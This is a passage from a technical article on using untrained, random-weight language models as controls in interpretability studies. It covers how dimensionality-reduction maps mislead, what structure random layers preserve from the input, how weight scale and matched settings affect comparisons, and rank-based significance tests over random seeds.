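t-SNE can even miss whole clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five real datasets, with between 58,000 and 11 million points, in which the affinities or neighbour lists fall clearly into blocks. The maps show a ball, a tangle or a large number of small fragments instead. For the three smallest datasets, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150 and two other ways of minimising the cost, without success. A different method revealed the clusters clearly, although its maps had a higher t-SNE cost. The fault therefore seems to lie in what t-SNE minimises, and running it for longer would not help.

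Yang and colleagues also checked the assumptions behind both proofs and found violations in every dataset they examined, including a set of handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as a successful example. So t-SNE can work on data that violates the assumptions, but the proofs give little assurance about any particular set of real embeddings.

A t-SNE map without groups is therefore weak evidence that the untrained control's embeddings contain no groups, as with the untrained molecular network in the previous section.

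### UMAP and PCA

UMAP, a popular alternative to t-SNE, has much the same problem. It also makes neighbours attract each other and other points repel. When Bergam and colleagues applied it to the blood cells and the impostor dataset, the positions of the clusters changed, but both maps showed similarly clear groups. UMAP was also very unstable on nearly equidistant points. It attracts neighbours more strongly than t-SNE does, which makes its clusters more compact, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, including a creator of UMAP.

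Repeating the analysis with different random starts does not always expose false structure. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, made 1,000 UMAP maps of one sample from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. The maps were almost identical, and they all had dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have. UMAP had fitted chance variations in the sample, which were the same in every run. To reduce this problem, the researchers add a little noise to the data or leave out some of the points before each run, then take the median position of each point across the runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure with little loss of quality.

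Principal component analysis (PCA) plots the data along the directions in which they vary most. Adding a constant to the squared distances doesn't remove the groups from a PCA plot either, but PCA, unlike t-SNE, also gives the share of the total variance that each direction explains. If the two groups in the earlier example have 50 points each, the direction that separates them explains 61% of the variance before the constant is added and 2.5% afterwards, so a reader can see that the difference between the groups now accounts for little of the variation.

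PCA, by contrast, can hide real groups. De Bodt et al. mapped language-model embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. The PCA plot was a blur, and its two directions explained only 6.6% of the variance.

### Using maps to compare two models

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using maps to notice unexpected things, such as duplicated samples, incorrect labels or a cluster, and to suggest hypotheses to test by other means. A map of an untrained model is useful in the same way. If its clusters follow sequence length or token identity, that property may also explain clusters in the trained model's map. But comparing the two maps can't show how much of a grouping pre-training added.

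The two maps must use the same sequences for a fair comparison, because a few points can change a whole map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the centre of the data. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it became their nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. In a test on language-model embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, adding 220 points between the clusters halved the map's silhouette score. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not reduce the score, because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters.

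Both models should also be plotted with the same pooling, distance measure and any rescaling of the embeddings, and with the same t-SNE perplexity, early exaggeration, step size and method of choosing starting positions. Both runs must continue until the points stop moving, which may take longer for one model, and the plots should have axes with the same scale. A single perplexity or random start can mislead, so it's better to show several of each for both models.

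Many researchers first use PCA to reduce the embeddings to a fixed number of dimensions, often 50. This number should also be the same for both models, but 50 dimensions may retain most of the variance in one model's embeddings and much less in the other's, so the retained share is worth reporting. Even at equal perplexity, t-SNE may magnify small differences in distance far more for the untrained model than for the trained one, because it fits the widths σᵢ to each model separately.

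## Why random weights preserve structure in the input

t-SNE can magnify small differences between an untrained model's embeddings, but it doesn't create those differences. Many of them come from the input. Random weights stay the same for every sequence once someone has drawn them, so an untrained network is a fixed function. It gives identical sequences identical embeddings, and it usually gives similar sequences similar ones.

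### From tokens to a pooled embedding

Most current language models, including ProtT5 and BERT, are transformers. An untrained transformer's token embeddings are random, but every occurrence of a token, such as leucine in ProtT5, gets the same embedding. When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each occurrence a new random vector, the interpretability scores of even a trained model fell to about chance.

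In each layer, attention then gives every token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens around it, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Residual connections add these results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the original token vector continues through the network. Finally, pooling averages all the token vectors.

Attention weights depend on the content of the sequence in a trained model, but they are almost equal in a model with random weights. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) shows this for a network with 768 dimensions and the usual GPT starting weights, which have a standard deviation of 0.02. The scores that determine the attention weights have a variance of only about 0.008, so a typical token gets a weight within about 10%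 of an equal share, and random attention amounts to a plain average.

Their formulas also show how much of a token's own vector remains after the first layer. Each entry of that vector has a variance of 0.0004. In this causal model, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and at position m attention adds an average with a variance of about 0.094/m. The average therefore outweighs the token's own vector up to about position 236. If the token vectors started with a variance of 1, the token's own vector would dominate from the first position, because layer normalisation rescales every vector before attention and so would keep the attention output the same size. How well an untrained model preserves token identity thus depends partly on the scale of its starting weights.

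### Random projection

If we ignore attention and the feed-forward networks, the pooled embedding is an average of random token vectors. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, represents a text as a "bag of words", a list of how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. Dividing this list by the length of the text gives a list of frequencies f. If E is a matrix with the random token vectors as its columns, the average token vector is Ef. Pooling therefore multiplies the frequencies by a random matrix, which is called random projection.

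The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, states that random projection roughly preserves distances. For any n points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a map into m dimensions that changes no squared distance between two points by more than a fraction ε, where m is proportional to

log n / ε².

The number of dimensions needed does not depend on how many the data had originally.

The proof first shows that a suitably scaled random matrix nearly preserves the length of a single vector, and that the probability of a larger error falls exponentially as m grows. The distance between two points is the length of their difference, so the same bound applies to it. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of points, so if m is large enough to make the probability of failure 1/n² for each pair, the probability that any pair fails is below one half. A slightly larger m makes it almost certain that the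 matrix nearly preserves every distance. Freksen also shows that such maps roughly preserve dot products.

For normally distributed token vectors with d entries, the squared distance between two pooled embeddings has a relative standard deviation of √(2/d), which is about 5% for 768 dimensions and 4% for 1,024. Random token vectors can therefore compress the frequencies of 50,000 words into 768 numbers while keeping most distances between texts nearly the same. For proteins, the 20 amino acid frequencies fit into 1,024 numbers without compression.

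### Composition

The expected distance follows from a short calculation. Let fₖ and gₖ be the frequencies of token k in two sequences, and let eₖ be its random vector, with d independent entries of mean zero and variance s². The difference between the pooled embeddings is

Σₖ (fₖ − gₖ) eₖ.

Squaring its length gives products of the form eⱼ·eₖ. For two different tokens, the expected product is zero. For a token with itself, it is d·s². The expected squared distance is therefore

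d·s² Σₖ (fₖ − gₖ)².

Only the difference in amino acid composition matters. Suppose one protein is 15% leucine and 5% lysine, another is 5% leucine and 15% lysine, and the rest of their composition is the same. The squared differences then sum to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If two families of proteins differ in this way, their embeddings will tend to form two groups, even though the model has learned nothing about either family.

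### Length

Composition also varies by chance, and it varies more in short sequences. Suppose that each position holds one of the 20 amino acids with equal probability, independently of the others. In a protein of length L, the frequency of each amino acid has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 / L. Adding up all 20 gives

0.95 / L,

which is 0.019 at length 50 and 0.0019 at length 500. Short proteins therefore lie about three times as far from the average embedding as long ones. With unequal probabilities pₖ, the 0.95 becomes 1 − Σpₖ², which makes little difference for real proteins.

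The expected squared distance between two proteins is the sum of their variances. In units of d·s², it is 0.038 for two short proteins, 0.0038 for two long ones and 0.021 for one of each. The long proteins form a dense core with the short ones scattered around it, and a short protein is on average closer to the long proteins than to other short ones. The short group would have a negative silhouette score even though length explains the pattern. This may partly explain why the untrained ProtT5 separated short proteins from long ones.

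Length also determines whether a difference in composition is visible. The 0.02 difference between the two families is about half the chance distance between two proteins of length 50, but about five times the chance distance at length 500.

This derivation is an illustration that leaves out attention, position, layer normalisation and the feed-forward networks. Leaving out attention matters little if every token attends equally to the whole sequence, because attention then adds the same average at every position and the pooled embedding still depends only on composition. Causal attention gives earlier tokens more weight. In a 100-token sequence with equal attention weights and no residual connection, the first token contributes 5.2% of the pooled attention output and the last only 0.01%. Two sequences with the same opening would therefore lie closer together than if only their composition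 mattered. Layer normalisation and the feed-forward networks make the embedding a nonlinear function of the tokens, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

### What the nonlinear steps add

A random projection preserves distances, but it can't make two classes easier to separate with a linear rule, because any linear rule for Ef is also a linear rule for f. A nonlinear step can make them easier to separate. For example, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 ways to divide the four corners of a square into two classes. It fails for the two that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class. If the square is centred at zero, adding the product of each point's two coordinates as a third coordinate makes those two divisions linearly separable too.

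Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 generalises this example. As Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains, it counts how many of the 2ᵖ ways to divide p points into two classes a flat boundary can produce. The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. For a boundary through the origin in N dimensions, the answer is

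C(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1.

If points are in general position, a hyperplane through the origin can separate every division of them into two classes when there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly half of the divisions when there are twice as many points as dimensions. Mapping the same points nonlinearly into more dimensions therefore makes more divisions separable, and random nonlinear features are usually enough to do this.

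Wieting and Kiela cite this theorem as the motivation for their random sentence encoders. One of these encoders multiplies each word vector by a random matrix, expanding it from 300 to 4,096 dimensions. It classified questions by type with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the unexpanded vectors, but was hardly more accurate on the sentiment of film reviews (77.4%, compared with 77.3%). Multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so the improvement presumably came from the nonlinear options that Wieting and Kiela allowed, such as taking the maximum over the words instead of the average.

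The theorem also applies to meaningless classes. If 1,024 proteins have embeddings of 1,024 numbers in general position, a linear rule can separate them perfectly even if the labels come from coin tosses. Perfect separation of the training examples is therefore not evidence of useful structure, so a classifier has to succeed on new sequences to provide that evidence.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a less helpful effect of the feed-forward networks, which also make the representations of unrelated inputs more similar. These networks use functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the outputs for any two inputs share a positive average. The next random matrix turns this average into a shared direction. Two unrelated random vectors have an expected cosine similarity of zero, but after one such network without a residual connection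 it is 1/π, or about 0.32. In 12-layer models that received random vectors as input, the average similarity between different sequences was 0.25 with feed-forward networks alone, about zero with attention alone and 0.46 with both. Attention strengthens the effect because it averages over tokens, which cancels much of what differs between them and preserves what they share.

A high cosine similarity between two sequences in an untrained model may come entirely from an offset that all embeddings share. This offset doesn't affect ordinary distances between embeddings, and subtracting the average embedding removes it. Its direction depends on the random seed, and its strength depends on the architecture. In a randomly initialised GPT-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, up to 10.2% of random inputs led to the same predicted next token, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In a small Llama-2 model, no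 token was predicted for more than 0.09% of inputs.

### Position

A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its tokens. Many models, including BERT, do this by adding a position vector to each token vector. In an untrained model, the vector for each position is random but fixed, so it carries information about position just as a token vector carries information about the token's identity.

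They also affect pooled embeddings. The average position vector depends only on the sequence's length, and for two sequences of lengths L < M, the expected squared distance between their averages is

d·s² (1/L − 1/M).

For lengths of 50 and 500, this is 0.018 in the earlier units, about the same as the chance variation in a short protein's composition. It raises the expected squared distance between a short protein and a long one from 0.021 to 0.039, while the expected squared distance between two short proteins stays at 0.038, so short proteins are no longer closer to long ones than to each other.

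Causal transformers can carry information about token position even without position vectors. The attention output at position m is roughly an average of m vectors, so its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/m. Chi and colleagues trained a small network to predict each token's position from the output of a frozen random transformer. The small network did better than always guessing the middle of the sequence, and its error fell as they added layers.

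Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found a second signal. The averages at positions 10 and 11 have ten tokens in common, so they are very similar. If the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between positions k and k + t is

√(k / (k + t)),

which is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. Before attention, this was the case about half the time, as expected by chance. After one layer of an untrained transformer, the figure was between 97% and 99%, depending on the task, and it stayed at 99% or more in the later layers. In the last layer of the trained models it had fallen to between 76% and 85%, so the untrained model preserved this signal better.

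The pattern did not appear when every token could attend to the whole sequence. It also largely disappeared when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.02, presumably because attention was no longer close to a plain average. The information about position is in how similar the tokens' embeddings are to each other. A probe given the untrained embeddings themselves predicted position poorly when test sequences used digits it had not seen in training, but a probe given each token's similarity to the last token did well.

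### Tokens that converge

Repeated averaging also makes the tokens within a sequence more alike. For layers that do nothing but average over the current and earlier tokens, Li and colleagues estimate the average similarity between two tokens, after L layers and with T tokens, as

1 − (1 − 1/T) / L².

For a long sequence, this gives 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after 12. Real attention layers with random weights followed the simplified version closely.

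Mathematicians have studied the same tendency by treating tokens as particles that move from layer to layer. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) considers attention alone and shows that tokens gather in clusters, for example at the corners of a polytope. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) adds layer normalisation, which keeps the tokens on a sphere, and shows that they still tend to cluster. In these models, the outcome depends heavily on the value matrix, which transforms the vectors before attention averages them.

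In causal attention, the first token attends only to itself and usually moves towards the direction that the value matrix stretches most, or its opposite. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet conjectured in 2024 that when the matrix stretches different directions by different positive amounts, almost all later tokens also end up in one of these two directions. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (Yi, 2026) disproves this with an example of two tokens in a plane. In about 38% of 20,000 random starts, the attention weights held the second token in a different stable direction. Yi also constructs a stable arrangement of three tokens in three directions at least 90° apart. But when several directions share the largest stretching factor, every arrangement other than a single cluster is unstable.

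These results describe a tendency that a particular untrained model may not follow. The theory uses the same weights in every layer and follows the tokens over unlimited time, whereas an untrained transformer has different random weights in each layer, includes feed-forward networks and often has only a few dozen layers. Residual connections can also preserve differences between tokens. In the earlier experiment on place names, most of the information in the token embeddings survived the random layers.

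Convergence can still mislead a reader of a token map. If the tokens of each sequence become similar, the map will group them by sequence. A label shared by all tokens in a sequence, such as species, will then appear to form clusters, even if sequences from the same species are no closer to each other than to sequences from other species.

### Calculation with random layers

Random layers can also take part in computation. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the random layers of small transformers and trained only the input's token and position vectors and the readout, which turns the final vector into a prediction. The tasks were adding modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, recalling a value that appeared beside a marker earlier in the sequence, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives the median accuracy over ten random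 starts for two-layer transformers with 1,024 dimensions.

| Task | Input vectors and readout trained | Only readout trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present before training, and that using them only requires finding the right way to encode the input. This has limited implications for an untrained control, because its input vectors are random too. When only the readout was trained (middle column), which is much like training a probe on an untrained model, accuracy on modular addition was about chance. The random layers could do the arithmetic only after training had arranged the numbers' input vectors suitably, partly in circles.

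The random layers also need to be wide. On modular addition, a 16-dimensional network with random layers was 1.3% accurate, while a fully trained network of the same size was 97.2% accurate. Zhong and Andreas explain that a wide random network contains many small subspaces, some of which happen to carry out a useful calculation, and that the trained input vectors direct the network's activity into one of them. Random layers work less well for tasks that need many dimensions or a lot of stored information. On a task of memorising arbitrary answers to 262,144 questions, a fully trained 128-dimensional network got 80.5% right and one with random layers got 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a 512-dimensional transformer with random layers predicted the next token about as well as a fully trained one with 32 dimensions. The transformer with random layers wrote mostly grammatical sentences that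 made little sense.

### What random weights cannot supply

An untrained model can thus preserve a sequence's length, which tokens it contains, how often each occurs and, in many architectures, their positions. It also preserves how much two sequences overlap. If token vectors have independent, zero-mean entries with variance s², the expected dot product of two sequences' average vectors is d·s² Σ fₖgₖ, where d is the vector dimension and fₖ and gₖ are the frequencies of token k in the two sequences. This grows with the number of shared tokens, so shared vocabulary alone can place texts on the same topic close together.

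Random weights can't supply the meaning of words if the input vectors don't already contain it. If the word vectors are random, the average word vectors for "the film was wonderful" and "the film was excellent" have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, because the sentences share three of their four words. "The film was dreadful" is just as similar to the first sentence, while "a superb movie", which shares no words with it, has a similarity of about zero.

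Adding more random layers doesn't help. The vectors for "excellent" and "dreadful" come from the same distribution, so a network in which the two are swapped is exactly as likely. Averaged over many random networks, "the film was wonderful" is therefore equally close to the other two sentences at every layer. In a single network it may be closer to one of them, but only by chance.

The result changes if the input vectors already reflect meaning. Wieting and Kiela credit pre-trained word vectors with most of the power of language systems at the time. Tokenization can also add a little information about meaning, since related words may share a token such as "wonder".

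A probe can learn some of the missing meaning from its labels. Given enough labelled reviews, it can learn that the random vector for "wonderful" indicates a positive review. But if "superb" never occurs in those reviews, the probe has no basis for treating it as positive, whereas a pre-trained model may already have given the two words similar vectors.

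## Which random model to use, and how many

The untrained models described so far differed in which weights were random. Elnaggar and colleagues used random weights throughout ProtT5, while the copies of Pythia in the experiment on place names kept their trained token embeddings. Either can serve as a control, but only the second kind keeps what the embeddings learned in training, so a trained model may beat one but not the other.

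### Six controls

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | The architecture and the exact weights from which training began | Every change that training made, including changes in the size of the weights |
| Fresh initialisation | The architecture and the published recipe for drawing the first weights | The same changes, and any link to the trained model's own starting weights |
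| Norm-matched random model | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | The arrangement of the weights within each matrix |
| Random layers above trained token embeddings | What the token embeddings learned | What the layers learned about combining tokens |
| Random orthonormal layers | Lengths and angles at each matrix multiplication, and usually the trained token embeddings | What the layers learned, with as little loss of input information as possible |
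| New noise at every token | The trained layers, the positions and the length of the sequence | The identity of the tokens, and everything that depends on it |

The step-0 checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the first training update, has an advantage over a fresh initialisation because it contains the random vectors the trained model started from. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) found in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* that the distances between less common words in a finished model still correlate with the distances between their random starting vectors. If two such words are close in the trained model partly by luck, the step-0 checkpoint will show that they started close, whereas a fresh initialisation would put different words together.

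To make norm-matched models, Heap and colleagues replaced each trained matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. They also randomised the token embeddings in one version and kept the trained ones in another. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the experiment on place names, limits the test to what the layers learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising a single block of the network, which tests whether a finding depends on that block.

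A random orthonormal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors. A square Gaussian matrix, scaled to preserve length on average, stretches some directions up to about twofold and shrinks others almost to nothing. A stack of Gaussian matrices can therefore lose information that a stack of orthonormal ones would keep. Researchers have used random orthonormal layers as a control for ELMo, an early language model with contextual embeddings.

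*The Dead Salmons* also lists a random rotation of the embeddings at one layer, which takes almost no compute. It suits claims about a single coordinate, such as the correlation between dimension 295 of ProtT5 and disorder. It is useless for claims about clusters or linear probes, because a rotation does not affect them.

The control with new noise at every token keeps its layers' trained weights, so it isn't an untrained model. It tests the measuring method. If a method still reports meaningful features when "leucine" or "wonderful" gets a different random vector each time it appears, those features can't come from the words or amino acids.

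### Why weight scale matters

Training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, in a GPT-2-style model, the standard deviation of the attention weights grew quickly in the lower layers early in training and more slowly in the higher layers. A step-0 model therefore differs from the trained one in the scale of its weights, even if the trained one has learned nothing relevant to the property under study.

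Changing only the scale of a random network's weights can change how it behaves. To set its attention weights, a transformer multiplies each token's vector by two matrices and takes dot products between the results. Making the entries of both matrices five times as large makes the attention scores 25 times as large, provided layer normalisation keeps the inputs the same size. In the 768-dimensional network from the previous section, the standard deviation of the scores would rise from about 0.09 to 2.2. A token one standard deviation above average would then get about nine times as much weight as an average one. The network would switch from nearly plain averaging to picking out a few tokens, without having learned which ones to pick.

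Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, measured the effect of scale in 156 networks with trained token embeddings and random layers. The standard deviation of the random weights ranged from 0.005 to 1. For 96 long documents, they followed two quantities from layer to layer. Document distinguishability is

u = |δ|² / √(tr C²),

where δ is the difference between a document's average token vector and the average over the other documents, and C is the covariance of the token vectors within the document. A high value means that each document's tokens form a tight group away from the rest. Document dimension, (tr C)² / tr C², is roughly the number of directions in which a document's tokens vary.

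At small scales, most of the random networks moved towards what Song et al. call collapse, in which the gaps between a document's tokens become tiny compared with the gaps between documents. At large scales, most moved towards noise, in which the documents become indistinguishable. By their deeper layers, 58 networks were mainly in the collapse region, 90 in the noise region and eight in the region that eight trained models occupied. So a token map coloured by document could show tight clusters for one random network and none for another, even though neither network's layers had learned anything.

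The trained models were also much more alike. They typically differed from their group average by a factor of about 1.2, compared with factors of 2 to 25 for random networks that shared an initialisation scheme but differed in architecture. A description of an untrained control therefore needs to include the scale of the weights and the treatment of the normalisation layers. Song and colleagues set these layers to their usual values in some runs and randomised them in others.

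Many studies draw random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the default in common software. For example, *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) redrew the language-model weights of four systems that handle images and text. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to between 12% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, which confirms that they lost their abilities. The paper also measured the alignment between two sets of internal directions on noise inputs, which fell from 0.75–0.99 to 0.62–0.74. It concludes that the high values come from the trained weights rather than from the architecture in general. That is reasonable for the model that fell from 0.99 to 0.74, but another fell only from 0.75 to 0.67. Some of the drop could also come from the change in weight scale, which could be tested using random weights with the same norms as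 the trained ones.

Norm matching reproduces the average size of a trained model's weights but not the few large values. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics* reports that after training many weights remain near zero while a minority grow large, whereas Gaussian noise with the same variance spreads the weights more evenly. Even so, Heap and colleagues found that their norm-matched models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 checkpoint was on several measures, and they suspect that the difference in weight size is the reason.

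It makes sense to run both the step-0 and norm-matched controls. If the trained model beats them by similar margins, weight scale probably doesn't explain its lead. If the margins are very different, the result depends on weight scale, and a single "untrained" score would hide this.

### What must stay equal

Everything except the weights must be the same for the trained and untrained models, including the preprocessing, the number of dimensions and the procedure for training the probe.

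Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, applies this rule to networks pre-trained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The random and pre-trained networks were tested with the same inputs, probe, and split between training and test data. Zare also confirmed that the random networks contained none of the trained weights. This check is worth copying because a control that accidentally keeps some trained weights will score too high and understate the benefit of pre-training.

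The same study includes unmatched comparisons, and Zare declines to draw conclusions from them. In one, some versions of a network received voltages in microvolts and another received them in volts, so the numbers differed by a factor of a million. In another, one network was scored on 3,000 EEG segments and the others on a different sample of 4,807. A gap in scores could come from the units or the sample.

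The choice of layer can also bias the comparison, in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose that all 12 layers of a model are equally informative, and that each layer's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. If these variations are independent, the best of the 12 scores will on average be 1.6 points above the true value. A researcher who compares the trained model's best layer with the untrained model's last layer will therefore overstate the trained model's advantage by an average of 1.6 points. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the layer in advance, or by choosing the best layer for each model using data not used in the final test.

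Treating the models equally means tuning their probes by the same procedure, even if the resulting settings differ. Many probes are trained with a penalty on the squared size of their weights. If one model's embeddings are ten times smaller, its probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, so its penalty is 100 times larger. With the same penalty strength for every model, that model would score lower even if it contained the same information. Rescaling each dimension to unit variance removes most of this problem, and choosing the penalty strength separately for each model, from the same range of values, deals with the rest.

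Pooling can also favour the trained model even when both models use the same method. BERT adds a special token to each sequence, and researchers often use its final vector to represent the whole sequence. This token starts out identical for every sequence, and in an untrained BERT it picks up only what random attention mixes in. Averaging over all tokens is fairer to the untrained model, so a researcher who prefers the special token should report results for both.

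### Seeds and the rank test

A single random model may be unusually good or bad by luck. Several, each drawn with its own random seed, show how much the score varies without training. They also allow a simple test. If the trained model were no different from the random ones, it would be as likely as any of them to have the highest score. With n random models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high as the trained one) / (n + 1).

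If the trained model beats all 19 random models, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If one random model matches or beats it, the p-value rises to 0.10. With five random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the gap.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained model itself. Without it, a trained model that beat every random one would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random draws can justify. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) points out that published genetic studies often make the same mistake with shuffled labels, and so understate their p-values by about one divided by the number of shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact for shuffles drawn under suitable conditions. In Zare's study, none of 100 label shuffles reached the real score on one task, so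 p was 1/101, or 0.0099. But the study used at most three seeds for random weights, and three seeds can't give a p-value below 0.25.

Nineteen seeds are often affordable because the random models need no training. Each still has to process all the sequences, which takes time for a very large model. With fewer seeds, a researcher can assume that the random scores follow a normal distribution and calculate

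t = (trained score − mean random score) / (s √(1 + 1/n)),

where s is the standard deviation of the random scores. Suppose that five random models average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the trained model scores 0.65. Then t is about 4.6, which with four degrees of freedom gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.005. This is much lower than 0.17, but it relies on an assumption that five scores can hardly check.

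Testing each of 12 layers separately takes more random models than testing one. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer would need a p-value of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random models. Comparing the trained model's best layer score with the best layer score of each random model requires only 19, as with a single layer, because the random models then have the same 12 chances to score well by luck.

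A small effect can produce a low p-value. If 19 random models all score between 0.799 and 0.801, a trained model at 0.802 gets p = 0.05, although training has added almost nothing. A low p-value also doesn't show that knowledge caused the difference. The test rejects the hypothesis that the trained model is one more draw from the random group. If the random models were drawn at the initial weight scale, a change in scale during training could be enough to reject that hypothesis. Papers should therefore report the difference in scores and how the random weights were drawn, along with the p-value.

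Varying the seed for the random weights also misses other kinds of variation, such as the choice of test sequences. A new set of proteins or reviews would give different scores. Resampling the sequences can estimate this variation if both models get the same resample and related sequences stay together. Zare similarly resamples participants for one EEG network, but keeps the probe's predictions fixed, so the intervals leave out variation from retraining the probe and from the random weights.

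Another source of variation is the pre-training run. Usually there is only one trained model, and a second run with different starting weights and a different order of data might score higher or lower. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained the language model RoBERTa three times on the same text. On a probing task about the main phrases of a sentence, the average score was 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. Using more random models would not reveal this variation. With one run, the conclusion applies only to that trained model, not to the training method in general.

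### Checkpoints through training

An untrained model is the starting point of a training run. If developers also release checkpoints from later in the run, researchers can measure the same property in each one and see when it appears.

Papadimitriou and Prince did this for the token embeddings of two open models, using 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. At each checkpoint, they calculated the distances between words and correlated them with outside measures of similarity. For meaning, they used people's ratings of word pairs in SimLex-999 and WordSim-353. For grammar, they used parts of speech, dictionary tags and classes of verbs, with a random grouping of words as a baseline. Because they compared distances, changes in the embeddings' coordinates did not matter.

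In Pythia, the correlation with SimLex came close to its final value within the first 10,000 of about 143,000 training steps (7%). The correlations with the individual grammatical measures peaked around 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level. OLMo gave similar results, except that its correlation with parts of speech kept rising. By the end of training, Pythia's embeddings correlated much better with ratings of similarity (0.56), as between "car" and "truck", than with ratings of relatedness (0.21), as between "car" and "road".

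The embeddings kept changing long after these measures had levelled off. Words of similar frequency continued to move closer together, and the pairs that converged most after step 20,000 were rare technical nouns and their plurals. Among the thousand most common words, only the top hundred lost all correlation with their random starting positions. The embeddings therefore do not acquire their structure at a single moment. The study covers only token embeddings, and contextual embeddings may acquire their structure on a different schedule.

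Song and colleagues did look at the later layers, in 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B. At step 256, almost none of the documents' deep-layer states were in the region typical of trained models, but by step 512 the great majority were. The step-0 model had also been in that region, but it differed from trained models in how its representations moved from layer to layer. In untrained networks, about 29% of the shift at one layer carried over to the next, while in trained models almost none did, and the step-0 model behaved like the untrained ones. Comparing only the positions of the first and last checkpoints would have missed that early training moved the model out of the region and then back into it.

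### Models pre-trained on shuffled text

Random weights remove everything that pre-training taught a model, so they can't show which property of the text mattered. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues tested this by changing the text. They pre-trained separate RoBERTa models on ordinary English, on the same sentences with their words shuffled, and on text whose words were replaced with random ones drawn according to their frequency. Shuffling destroys word order but keeps the information about which words occur together in a sentence, while random replacement destroys both. They then fine-tuned each model, along with one that started from random weights, on labelled text in normal order. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

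| Task | Random weights | Random words | Shuffled sentences | Normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting paraphrases despite swapped words (PAWS) | 56.6 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 65.7 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 82.0 | 83.2 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | 81.5 | 85.6 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

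On PAWS, normal pre-training added 37.9 points to the score from random weights. Pre-training on random words accounts for 2.0 of those points, information about which words occur together for 31.1, and word order for only 4.8, although PAWS was designed to require it. Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, the model pre-trained on shuffled sentences averaged 3.3 points below the normal one. Sinha et al. concluded that information about which words occur together largely explains the success of this kind of pre-training.

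Fine-tuning complicates this conclusion, because a model can learn word order from the labelled examples. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those examples as well, accuracy fell only slightly at detecting duplicate questions but noticeably on PAWS. The models pre-trained on shuffled sentences had evidently learned to use word order during fine-tuning.

Word order had a larger effect when the frozen models were probed. On detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, the model pre-trained on normal text scored 81.8%, compared with 58.4% for the one pre-trained on shuffled sentences and 57.4% for the one pre-trained on random words. But the model pre-trained on shuffled sentences was better at identifying which words a sentence contained, scoring 64.0% to the normal model's 31.8%. Normal pre-training apparently made word order easier to recover from the final layer but made the words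 themselves harder to recover.

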